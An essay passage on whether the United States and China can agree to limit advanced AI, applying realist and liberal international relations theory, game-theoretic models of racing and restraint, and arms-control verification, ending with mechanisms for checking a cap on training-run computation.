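Concessions can also be harder to agree on when they change the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for small islands that he seems to have considered necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Beijing might see an agreement to stop building data centres in a similar way, since it would leave China weaker in the next negotiation.

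Making concessions in small steps reduces this danger. In the models Powell analysed, states can keep making concessions without war as long as each one changes the balance only a little. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, a concession is sure to cause a war only if it shifts the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points. This is an argument for cutting AI capacity in stages small enough that neither side becomes vulnerable.

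Powell identified the cost of arms as another reason to limit them. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost so much that it would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He even asked whether the country had a duty to start the war at the best moment. A state can be confident of deterring its rival and still consider attacking to escape the expense, so an agreement that makes deterrence cheaper also makes war less attractive.

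### Relative gains

Rivals may refuse an agreement that would leave both better off. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that liberals had misunderstood how anarchy discourages cooperation. In Grieco's view, liberals treated states as caring only about their own gains. But a partner may later become an enemy, so a state also has to consider whether the other will gain more and use that advantage to increase its power.

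Grieco expressed this as a formula. A state's satisfaction with a deal equals its own gain, minus *k* times the amount by which its rival gains more. *k* measures how much the state worries about that gap, and is larger between enemies than between allies. Suppose joint research on AI safety would be worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, because China would learn more from it. With *k* at 0.5, the United States values the deal at 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 and accepts. With *k* at 2, it values the deal at 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 and refuses, even though the deal would make it better off in absolute terms.

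Concern about relative gains also explains why rivals argue over ratios, as Japan and the United States did in 1922 over a difference of one and a half battleships. A limit that would reduce everyone's costs can still fail because the parties cannot agree on who should stay ahead and by how much.

Powell argued in "Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory" (1991) that the importance of a rival's larger gain depends on whether the rival could later use it in a war. If war would be too destructive for anyone to start, states can judge a deal by what they get from it themselves. By this reasoning, nuclear weapons should have made the United States and China less sensitive to relative gains in AI, unless they expect AI to make nuclear retaliation ineffective.

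Duncan Snidal showed in the same year that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation when there are only two states, but has a much weaker effect when there are more. If two of ten equal states cooperate, both gain on the other eight. A state that stays out to avoid losing ground to one partner will lose ground to several others.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons why states care about relative gains.

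The dispute matters less for AI than it might, because Snidal's result supports the realists when there are only two states, and the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. Snidal also found, more helpfully for those who want an agreement, that relative gains matter much less if the states were not tempted to cheat each other in the first place. Preventing terrorists from obtaining a dangerous model, or preventing the loss of control over one, may be such a case, since neither government gains an edge by letting it happen. Limits on military uses of AI are harder, because each side would like the other to comply while it does not.

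### Whether AI would shift power so far and so fast

The example depends on the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in a single year, and nobody knows whether AI could cause such a fall. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes the danger seriously enough to study how to reduce it, but calls the relevant capabilities speculative. AI might help a state design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. To dictate terms to a nuclear power, however, the state would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, and a few surviving missiles might be enough to deter it.

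The historical record also suggests caution about the realist argument. According to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), economic shifts large and rapid enough to provoke a preventive war are exceedingly rare. A new weapon can change the balance of power faster than economic growth does, so the realist argument is stronger if advanced AI can do the same.

The nearest precedent for a decisive advantage is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not force the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or give up its own bomb programme. It had few bombs at first, and a war would have been terrible even for the winner. This history should count against confident predictions that a lead in AI would let one side dictate terms, though it would not apply to a lead that disabled an opponent's weapons.

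Some realists also seem to doubt that any lead will last. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, treats great-power competition as endemic. According to a summary by India's World, he expects the United States, China and Russia to remain the three great powers for the next fifty years. That forecast is hard to reconcile with one of them gaining a lasting decisive advantage.

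Whether the declining state attacks depends on its losses from war as well as the size of the shift. If those losses were 4 instead of 1, fighting now would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, no more than the best peace offer, and the state would have no reason to attack. A nuclear war would bring far greater losses. Ways of stopping a rival's progress that involve smaller losses are the greater worry, because the declining state might consider them worthwhile even when the danger it faces is uncertain.

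Doubts among experts may not reassure governments, however. Patell and Guest argue that a rival might take extreme measures because it believes a decisive advantage is coming, whether or not one is possible. It may also misjudge who controls the technology. They cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. Realists can therefore keep much of their argument even if they claim only that leaders fear AI will suddenly shift power.

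### Defensive realists and bargains between near-equals

Defensive realists are much more hopeful about agreements, because they think states usually want security more than dominance and can often get it without threatening others. Jervis's account of the security dilemma supports them, because it implies that rivals have less to fear when defence is easier than attack. Charles Glaser argued in "Realists as Optimists" (1994) that cooperation can be a form of self-help. A state that might lose an arms race is safer with a treaty, and one that builds only defences can show that it does not want a fight.

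Fearon's model supports the claim about defence. Suppose that a war would cost each side a tenth of what they are fighting over, and that each has an even chance of winning whoever attacks first. Both will then prefer peace under any division that gives each side between 40 and 60 per cent. If the attacker instead has a 60 per cent chance of winning, only an equal split leaves neither side with a reason to attack. If the defender has a 60 per cent chance, the acceptable range widens to between 30 and 70 per cent. Fearon doubted that an advantage in attacking often makes peace impossible, but thought it could make other disputes harder to settle.

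It is unclear whether AI favours attack or defence, since the same model can find software flaws for either. The answer could also differ between fields. For example, AI could make networks easier to defend but submarines easier to find. Defensive realists would want to limit the uses that favour attack and leave the others alone, which is sensible if the two can be separated.

Realists of every kind can predict a bargain between near-equals. Neither side can dictate terms, so each has to offer the other something, and equal limits give neither a worrying relative gain. Powell argues more precisely that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace preserves. In the worked example, the surplus is 2, the total amount the war would destroy. The rising state could get 4 by fighting now and 8 by fighting next year, so the shift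 is worth 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, which exceeds the surplus. When the relative strength of near-equals changes slowly, the shift stays below the surplus, and this is how a realist would explain the agreements of 1972.

The best American and Chinese AI models are only months apart, but the United States has a much larger lead in chips. A realist who thinks models matter most could predict a bargain, while one who thinks chips matter most could predict that the United States will impose terms. This makes the theory hard to test unless realists say in advance which kind of power counts.

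### When a leading state can show restraint

If the danger comes from a promise nobody can trust, the leading state might try to make its promise credible. Patell and Guest study this with a model of two states. State A, which stands for the United States, is about to gain a decisive advantage in AI. It is either aggressive or restrained, meaning it has no wish to exploit the advantage against its rival, State B. Only A knows which type it is, and B has to decide what to do before it finds out.

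The states move in order. First A sends a signal of restraint, such as a public promise. B sees the signal and either fights a preventive war or waits. If B waits, A gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. When the signal is a promise that A would pay a penalty for breaking, the payoffs are:

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| B fights | −*c*, the cost of war | −*c* |
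| B waits and A exploits its lead | *V*<sub>D</sub> − *m* if aggressive, −*m* if restrained | −*V*<sub>B</sub>, which is worse than war |
| B waits and A holds back | 0 | 0 |

*V*<sub>D</sub> is what an aggressive A gains from dominance, and *m* is the penalty. An aggressive A will hold back only if *m* is at least as large as *V*<sub>D</sub>. B can then safely wait, even though it still does not know whether A is aggressive.

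The leading state cannot convince its rival that it will show restraint by spending money it would lose however it acted later. An aggressive government would also spend heavily on a gesture of goodwill, because avoiding a war now would let it dominate the rival later, and so it has more to gain from being believed than a restrained government does. Promising to pay in regular instalments fails for the same reason. A deposit can work if the leading state loses it by exploiting its lead and gets it back otherwise, but the deposit has to be as large as the gain from dominance.

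In one special case, the signal can also show B whether A's government is aggressive or restrained. If an aggressive government would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, and the penalty is large enough, only a restrained government will accept the penalty. An aggressive one will go to war instead.

It is hard to find a penalty large enough to stop the stronger side from breaking its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that dominated them. Losing a sum that looks enormous today might also matter little to a country that advanced AI had made much richer. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.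 The United States might attack the host as well as China, but it would have to strike both at once.

Because governments change, Patell and Guest also consider a version in which a restrained A may become aggressive before it gains its advantage. B should wait only if the probability of this is at most *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, the cost of war divided by the harm B would suffer if A exploited its lead. If that harm were twenty times as bad as a war, B would fight unless it put the probability at 5 per cent or less. This threshold presumably matters only when the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government, since a penalty that matched the gain from dominance would restrain the new leaders too.

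Patell and Guest are more optimistic about realistic conditions than about this worst case. B may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States will gain one, and it may expect to catch up within a few years. US restraint would then have to remain credible only until B caught up, and fairly weak measures could bring B's estimate of the danger below the threshold. For example, the United States could require the president to consult Congress before any first strike, or appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty.

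## Why liberals expect rivals to reach agreements

Liberals accept the realist starting point that no authority can make states keep their word. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, also assumed, as realists do, that governments are rational and selfish, to show that such governments would still have reason to build institutions and cooperate through them. Keohane was writing about trade, money and oil, and asked whether the rules that the United States had set up after 1945 could outlast its dominance.

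Keohane used "cooperation" to mean that governments adjust conflicting policies, often after threats as well as offers. He distinguished this from harmony, where interests already fit together and nobody has to change anything. Hostility between Washington and Beijing is therefore not by itself evidence that they won't reach an agreement. Keohane also did not assume that the terms would be fair. In the 1940s, for example, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves, which made it harder for London to refuse American plans.

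### What institutions do for selfish governments

Keohane borrowed much of the argument from economics. Used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only a middling price, so owners of good cars keep them, and sales that would have suited both sides never happen. A dealer with a reputation to protect can solve the problem. Similarly, if Beijing cannot tell whether an American promise to slow down is sincere, it will discount the promise, and an agreement that both governments would have liked may fail.

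Institutions make bargaining easier. Governments with standing rules and a regular place to meet do not have to start over on every issue, and they can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. For example, a US-Chinese commission for reporting AI accidents could later also handle advance notice of large training runs with little extra effort.

Keohane thought that supplying information mattered even more. Shared rules give governments a standard for judging each other's conduct, and an international secretariat can give every member the same facts. Officials who meet often also learn what their counterparts are likely to do. Monitoring is easier when there are few governments to watch, so it should be simpler with only two leading rivals in AI, although concern about relative gains is also greater.

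Institutions also make reputation matter more, because a government that breaks a rule in one field makes others warier of dealing with it in other fields. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war trade treaty, a discriminatory tariff was a violation that justified retaliation, not just a dispute over one product. American officials who wanted to protect an industry therefore often persuaded foreign suppliers to limit their exports. Import quotas would have been simpler and kept more of the money in the United States, but they would have openly broken the rules.

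Keohane thought institutions were harder to create than to maintain, since it had taken a dominant state to establish those for trade and money and an oil crisis to establish the International Energy Agency. His theory is therefore better at explaining why existing institutions survive than at predicting new ones, and limits on advanced AI would mostly have to be new. A serious AI accident might prompt states to create them, as the oil crisis prompted states to create the agency.

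### An authoritarian rival and private firms

Keohane made these claims about advanced market economies, most of them American allies. China is not an ally, and its government deliberates in secret. Keohane argued that such governments find it hard to convince others that they intend to honor what they sign, and so lose agreements they wanted. American debates are public, but they may reveal that the country's leaders cannot deliver what they promise, and the next president may reverse those commitments. Beijing could reasonably doubt American promises as much as Washington doubts Chinese ones.

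The institutions Keohane describes give governments information about each other, but much of what matters about advanced AI is known only inside private companies. China would therefore need assurances about Anthropic and OpenAI as well as about the US government.

Other liberals emphasize trade, which gives each country something to lose from a conflict and gives exporters a reason to press for good relations. Norman Angell argued in the classic *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable among industrial nations. Four years later, some of Europe's closest trading partners were at war. Dale Copeland argued in "Economic Interdependence and War" (1996) that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. The trade argument can apply to an authoritarian state, since China's leaders need economic growth too. It fits AI less well, because Washington and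 Beijing are each trying to depend less on the other for the technology. American firms also disagree about the chip trade. Nvidia wants Chinese customers, while the head of Anthropic supports restrictions on chip sales.

The liberal claim about domestic politics is the hardest to apply. Michael Doyle argued in "Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs" (1983) that liberal states hardly ever fight one another, partly because citizens who would bear the burdens of a war can restrain their leaders. His argument covers only pairs of liberal states, so it does not apply to the United States and China. A weaker claim might apply to them, which is that leaders can make believable public promises if they would suffer at home for breaking them. Jessica Weeks argued in "Autocratic Audience Costs" (2008) that party elites can punish leaders in some authoritarian states too. Elites are less able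 to do so where one person dominates the party, and that is probably more true of China now than it was twenty years ago.

Public opinion in the United States seems to favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, until it is demonstrably safe. Organised interests may have more influence than public opinion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that much of the lobbying that promotes the story of a race with China comes from the technology industry. It compares this with past cases in which groups that had inside information and an interest in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats.

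### Cooperation when the game repeats

Liberals and realists often argue over the same small model, the prisoner's dilemma. In an AI version, two states choose every year whether to restrain their programmes or race. Each cell gives the year's benefit to State A, then to State B:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. If they choose only once, both race and get 1, although both could have had 3 if neither had raced.

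Keohane objected that governments usually deal with each other again and again. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other races, and from then on races for ever. Let *d* be the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's. A state then compares:

- keeping the agreement: 3/(1 − *d*)
- cheating: 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both by 1 − *d* turns the condition for keeping the agreement into 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, which holds when *d* is 0.5 or more. The political scientist Robert Axelrod popularized a more forgiving strategy called tit for tat, in which a state starts by cooperating and then copies its rival's last move. With these payoffs, tit for tat sustains the agreement only if *d* is at least two-thirds, because a less patient rival would profit by cheating every other year.

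Hidden cheating raises the minimum *d* needed to sustain an agreement. If a breach goes unseen for *k* years, the cheater gets 5 in each of those years before the punishment starts, and the agreement holds only if *d*<sup>*k*</sup> is at least 0.5. If the breach goes unseen for four years, *d* must be at least about 0.84.

These calculations assume that the injured state can still retaliate, and with advanced AI it might not be able to. Suppose that by the time the breach comes to light, there is a probability *w* that the cheat has won for good and will go on collecting 5 a year. If the breach takes one year to discover, *d* must now be at least 0.5/(1 − *w*). Once *w* reaches one half, *d* would have to be 1 or more, so no amount of patience is enough. The lowest values of *d* that sustain the agreement are:

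| Years before discovery | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 | none |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | none |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.96 | none |

Impatience is probably not the main obstacle. A government that values next year at 0.9 of this year would keep the agreement even if it could cheat unseen for six years, provided that cheating could not win. If cheating would be discovered after one year, the same government would cheat once *w* passed about 0.44. If winning were worth 20 a year instead of 5, no government would keep the agreement at a *w* of 0.11. Early detection would then help mainly because a cheat caught within months is less likely to have won already.

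The liberal model therefore suits some AI agreements much better than others. A state gains little of lasting value by failing to report an accident or answer a hotline, and its rival can respond in kind next time. The model fits a cap on training runs less well, because a run that breaks the cap might decide the contest.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, studied a contest that ends in this way. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two countries develop AI at a normal or an accelerated pace until one of them reaches AGI. Getting there first is worth *A* and second *B*, and both pay a cost *c* for the shared dangers if either has hurried. When only one hurries, the careful country still gets there first with probability *x*, which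 is less than one half. If they choose only once, hurrying while the other is careful brings an expected gain, before the cost *c*, of:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2. When *c* is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is above 2, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

Over many rounds, restraint can survive even with a smaller *c* if mutual restraint brings better returns from ordinary AI than a mutual race would and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. An agreement would then be easier to keep while AGI seems far off, which is a reason to start early. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could also create conditions for cooperation.

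### Why winning the race might be worse than restraint

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this is not true of superintelligence. They were responding to calls for an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project. A commission that advises Congress had recommended such a programme to develop AGI in November 2024.

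Katzke and Futerman grant, as such proposals assume, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage and that governments know it. But they argue that a state would have to survive three dangers to benefit from winning.

One danger is preventive war, which realists also warn about. The rival might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Secrecy might prevent this, but such a large project would be hard to hide. If the rival's spies can steal the results, it has less reason to attack, but the leading state loses its lead. The rival might also hold back if it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

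The winner might also lose control of the AI it had built. A system able to overpower every army would endanger its makers too. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it more likely. Gaining such an advantage probably requires very fast progress, because slow progress would give other states time to catch up or interfere. Fast progress leaves little time to work out methods of control.

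Even an obedient system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman fear for American democracy because such a system would make a coup much easier. China's leaders might similarly fear a general or company executive who controlled one.

If these dangers are large enough, each state would rather restrain itself as long as the other does the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Say that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2, and restraining alone 0. Neither state wants to cheat a partner it trusts, because 4 is better than 3. But a state that expects its rival to race will race as well, because 2 is better than 0. If the rival restrains itself with probability *q*, the choices are worth:

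- restraint: 4*q*
- racing: 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Restraint is the better choice when *q*, the chance that the rival will also restrain itself, is above two-thirds. The worse a race would be, the less a state needs to trust its rival. In their example, Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint at 10 and mutual racing at 1. If racing alone is worth 2 and restraining alone is worth 0 (their table appears to swap these two values), restraint is better whenever *q* is above one in nine. They conclude that even very imperfect inspections could be enough.

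### What leaders believe about the danger

States are in a trust dilemma only if their leaders believe that winning is dangerous. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that mutual restraint can be stable if leaders think the probability that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad a catastrophe would be. This threshold is 50 per cent if the two are equal, and 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. A reader replied that leaders might value victory very highly, because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death.

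Presidents would have to make the agreement, not company heads. Trump has publicly treated winning as the goal, and Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. They also find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies do, however, and Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach it, with investments of more than $53 billion.

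In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), a speech in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping asked how people should get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He also urged countries to keep AI safe and controllable, according to RIA Novosti's *Си Цзиньпин призвал обеспечить безопасность и возможность контролировать ИИ* (2026). But Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took his presence at the conference as a sign that Beijing wants to make AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Xi may well believe both that AI is dangerous and that China must be strong in it. Neither president's public statements show what he would do if his advisers told him that his country was about to win.

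Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, the new government institutes for AI safety, and President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

One unworried government is enough to start a race. Suppose the United States has the payoffs of the trust dilemma and China those of the prisoner's dilemma. China races whatever the United States does. The United States expects this and races too, because racing then gives it a payoff of 2 and holding back gives it 0. The same thing happens if China is worried but the United States thinks it is not. Each government therefore has reason to let the other see what its own experts fear.

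A government that is ahead might choose restraint even if its rival races. In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses develops AI more slowly but safely. Suppose that the winner takes everything, uncertainty about the technology is moderate, catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good, and the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both sides behaved alike. By their formulas, the leader does best to pause, because it would still win about 65 per cent of the time. The laggard does best to race, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. It would have even more reason to race if it feared catastrophe less than the leader did.

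In Roussel and colleagues' model, "pausing" means developing AI carefully rather than banning it, since a state that pauses can still win. They find that the temptation to race is greatest when the two sides are almost level, because a short sprint could then decide the winner. Realists, by contrast, see near-equality as the best condition for a bargain.

### The realist reply and the liberal answer

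A realist can accept that winning is dangerous and still advise racing. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will race, even though it may be risking human extinction.

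The payoffs of the trust dilemma may also understate the harm from misplaced trust. Restraining alone is worth 0, only 2 less than mutual racing. If it meant subjection to the rival and were worth −20, restraint would be the better choice only if the rival were more than about 96 per cent likely to restrain itself too. Few inspection systems could offer that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman rely on the idea of a decisive advantage to show that racing is dangerous, but the possibility of such an advantage also makes it more dangerous to be left behind.

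Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead, spend part of it on safety, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan would work only if China refrained from attacking first and then either accepted American terms or lost without inflicting more harm than Washington could bear. The American government would also have to want to spend its lead on safety.

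Realists can add that Keohane's examples involve losses from which a government can recover. A government cheated over a tariff can retaliate next year, but one that has lost its nuclear deterrent may have no means of retaliating. Better information would not solve the commitment problem either.

Liberals can reply that the realist calculation counts the harm of losing more fully than the harm of racing. If the dangers of war and loss of control are as great as Katzke and Futerman think, racing should have negative payoffs too. If the payoffs are −5 for racing alone, −10 for mutual racing and still −20 for restraining alone, restraint is the better choice when the rival is more than 53 per cent likely to restrain itself. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a government should fear the race as much as it fears defeat. Settling it requires evidence about AI systems, which American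 and Chinese scientists could gather together even if their governments remained rivals.

In 1995, Keohane and Martin criticised realists such as Mearsheimer for not saying when their generalisations hold. Fear of cheating did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from agreeing to limit missile defences in 1972, when each could have destroyed the other. But each could also have responded to a breach before it gave the other a decisive advantage, so the case supports AI agreements only where rivals could do the same.

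Small steps can sometimes create that condition too, because they limit shifts in power. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling recommended dividing a large promise into small ones, so that a party that cheats early gains little and loses the benefits of the later promises. Washington and Beijing could begin by reporting accidents and notifying each other of training runs, and move on to limits only after both had kept to the earlier steps. But if a single training run could bring a decisive advantage, even a small loosening of the limits might be too risky.

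## Verification and the risk of showing a rival too much

Throughout history, states have mostly armed without agreed limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes much of this to verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. Inspections can discourage cheating, because a state has less reason to cheat when its rival would find out early. But inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, and what they see may also help its rival defeat it.

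### The trade-off between transparency and security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. The monitoring state needs a good enough chance of detecting a secret programme. But if it learns too much, it may gain more by using that knowledge in an arms race or a war than by keeping the agreement.

In a simple version of the model, two states again divide a prize worth 10 in all, and next year is worth 0.9 of this year. An arms race would leave each with 4, so an agreement saves 2. The inspected state could start a secret programme for 0.36. The programme has an even chance of succeeding within a year, after which the state could demand 8. The most its rival will offer for compliance is 6, because the rival could get 4 from the race. If inspectors would catch an unfinished programme with probability *p*, the inspected state compares:

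- complying: 0.9 × 6 = 5.4
- cheating: −0.36 + 0.9 × [0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (4*p* + 6(1 − *p*))] = 5.94 − 0.9*p*

It complies if *p* is at least 0.6, so the inspections can be far from perfect. This assumes the inspectors learn nothing else useful.

Now suppose that they do. The inspected state can expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth −0.36 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4) = 5.04. To keep it in the agreement, the rival must leave it at least 5.04/0.9 = 5.6, and so can keep at most 4.4. If the inspections raised the rival's payoff in an arms race from 4 to more than 4.4, no division would satisfy both.

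In the model, two states can agree without inspectors if spies and satellites are likely enough to detect cheating. When detection is less likely, they can still agree as long as inspections are safe for the inspected side. Otherwise, they reach no agreement. Without the trade-off between verifying compliance and revealing too much to a rival, the states would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

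### Iraq, battleships and missiles

The risk of exposing Saddam Hussein to his enemies helps explain why Iraq obstructed UN inspectors. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where Saddam lived and question the security office that guarded him, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving way to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Most American leaders took the refusals as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

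The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and shipyards built them in the open. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, because conscripts could quickly enlarge an army and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it.

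In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on medium-range missiles. American officials later concluded that they could not accept such inspections of their own sites, because Soviet inspectors would see too much. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

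The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Their explanation is strongest where documents show officials weighing the risk of inspections, as in Britain and Iraq. It is less certain for the 1972 missile limits, which they attribute to better satellites.

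### Technologies with civilian uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the 1972 limits more to a growing difference between Soviet missiles and space rockets than to any improvement in the satellites. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and military missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. By the end of the decade it was putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads, so American analysts could tell the two apart.

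Two properties of a technology may affect the chances of arms control. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors need closer access. The second is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. If it is used everywhere, inspectors will learn about much more than the banned weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies. Agreements were scarcest in what they call the "dead zone", where a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. They place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 in this zone. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between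 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might disclose too much about other American space systems.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from other military activity, so states could let inspectors in without revealing much about their armed forces.

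Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because its military and civilian uses look alike and states will not let rivals examine the algorithms. They suggest that governments limit what states do with AI instead of what they build. But a victim could then respond only after the harm was done, which would be too late if the breach had already decided the contest.

Vaynman and Volpe's prediction about AI is an extrapolation, because the 24 technologies they studied are weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and they left out components such as microprocessors. If a rule covers both civilian and military uses, no one has to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have been easy to check but hard on civilians. A cap on the size of AI training runs would be a milder rule of this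 kind. It would apply to a bank's model as much as an army's, but companies could keep using the models they already had.

### How inspectors could check a cap on training runs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines in detail a cap on the computation anyone may use to train one model. Scher and Thiergart chose this cap because the amount of computation is a rough proxy for how dangerous a model is, though they expect it to become a poorer one.

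The two governments would start by declaring who owns AI chips, how many they own and where the chips are. Each would learn the scale of the other's computing and the addresses of its data centres, which an enemy could use as a target list. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, still consider this information much less sensitive than what the chips are doing. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a chip registry could be ready in under a year, although millions of chips that nobody has tracked centrally are already in use.

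Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and check the identifying numbers on a random sample. Cameras and guarded gates would show whether chips left afterwards. The visits would confirm the declaration, but inspectors might also learn how a company arranges its machines and protects them from intruders. Scher and Thiergart thought that governments could start counting within a year and be monitoring entrances continuously within two. Alternatively, chips could respond to signals from servers in known places, which would show roughly where the chips are and spare the host a visit. That would take two to four years and might require new chips with better security.

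The next task is to confirm what the chips compute, which involves the most valuable secrets. A model's code and weights can be worth more to a rival than the building that holds them. Inspectors would only need to show that the computing time unaccounted for was too little for a forbidden job, so they would not have to understand every job. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, 1.08 million remain. If a forbidden run would need at least 5,000 chips for the same 90 days, or 10.8 million chip-hours, the unaccounted time at one centre is a tenth of that. But inspectors would have to add up the unaccounted time across the whole country, and with ten such centres, accounting for 95 per cent would still leave enough for the run.

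Companies could account for their chip-hours by declaring each job and letting inspectors rerun a sample. The inspectors would do this in a data centre that both sides trusted, and only a verdict such as "as declared" would leave it. In principle the inspectors would learn nothing else, but a leak could give away the whole model. Scher and Thiergart say such a data centre would be hard to achieve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proofs of how a model was trained as still needing research and development.

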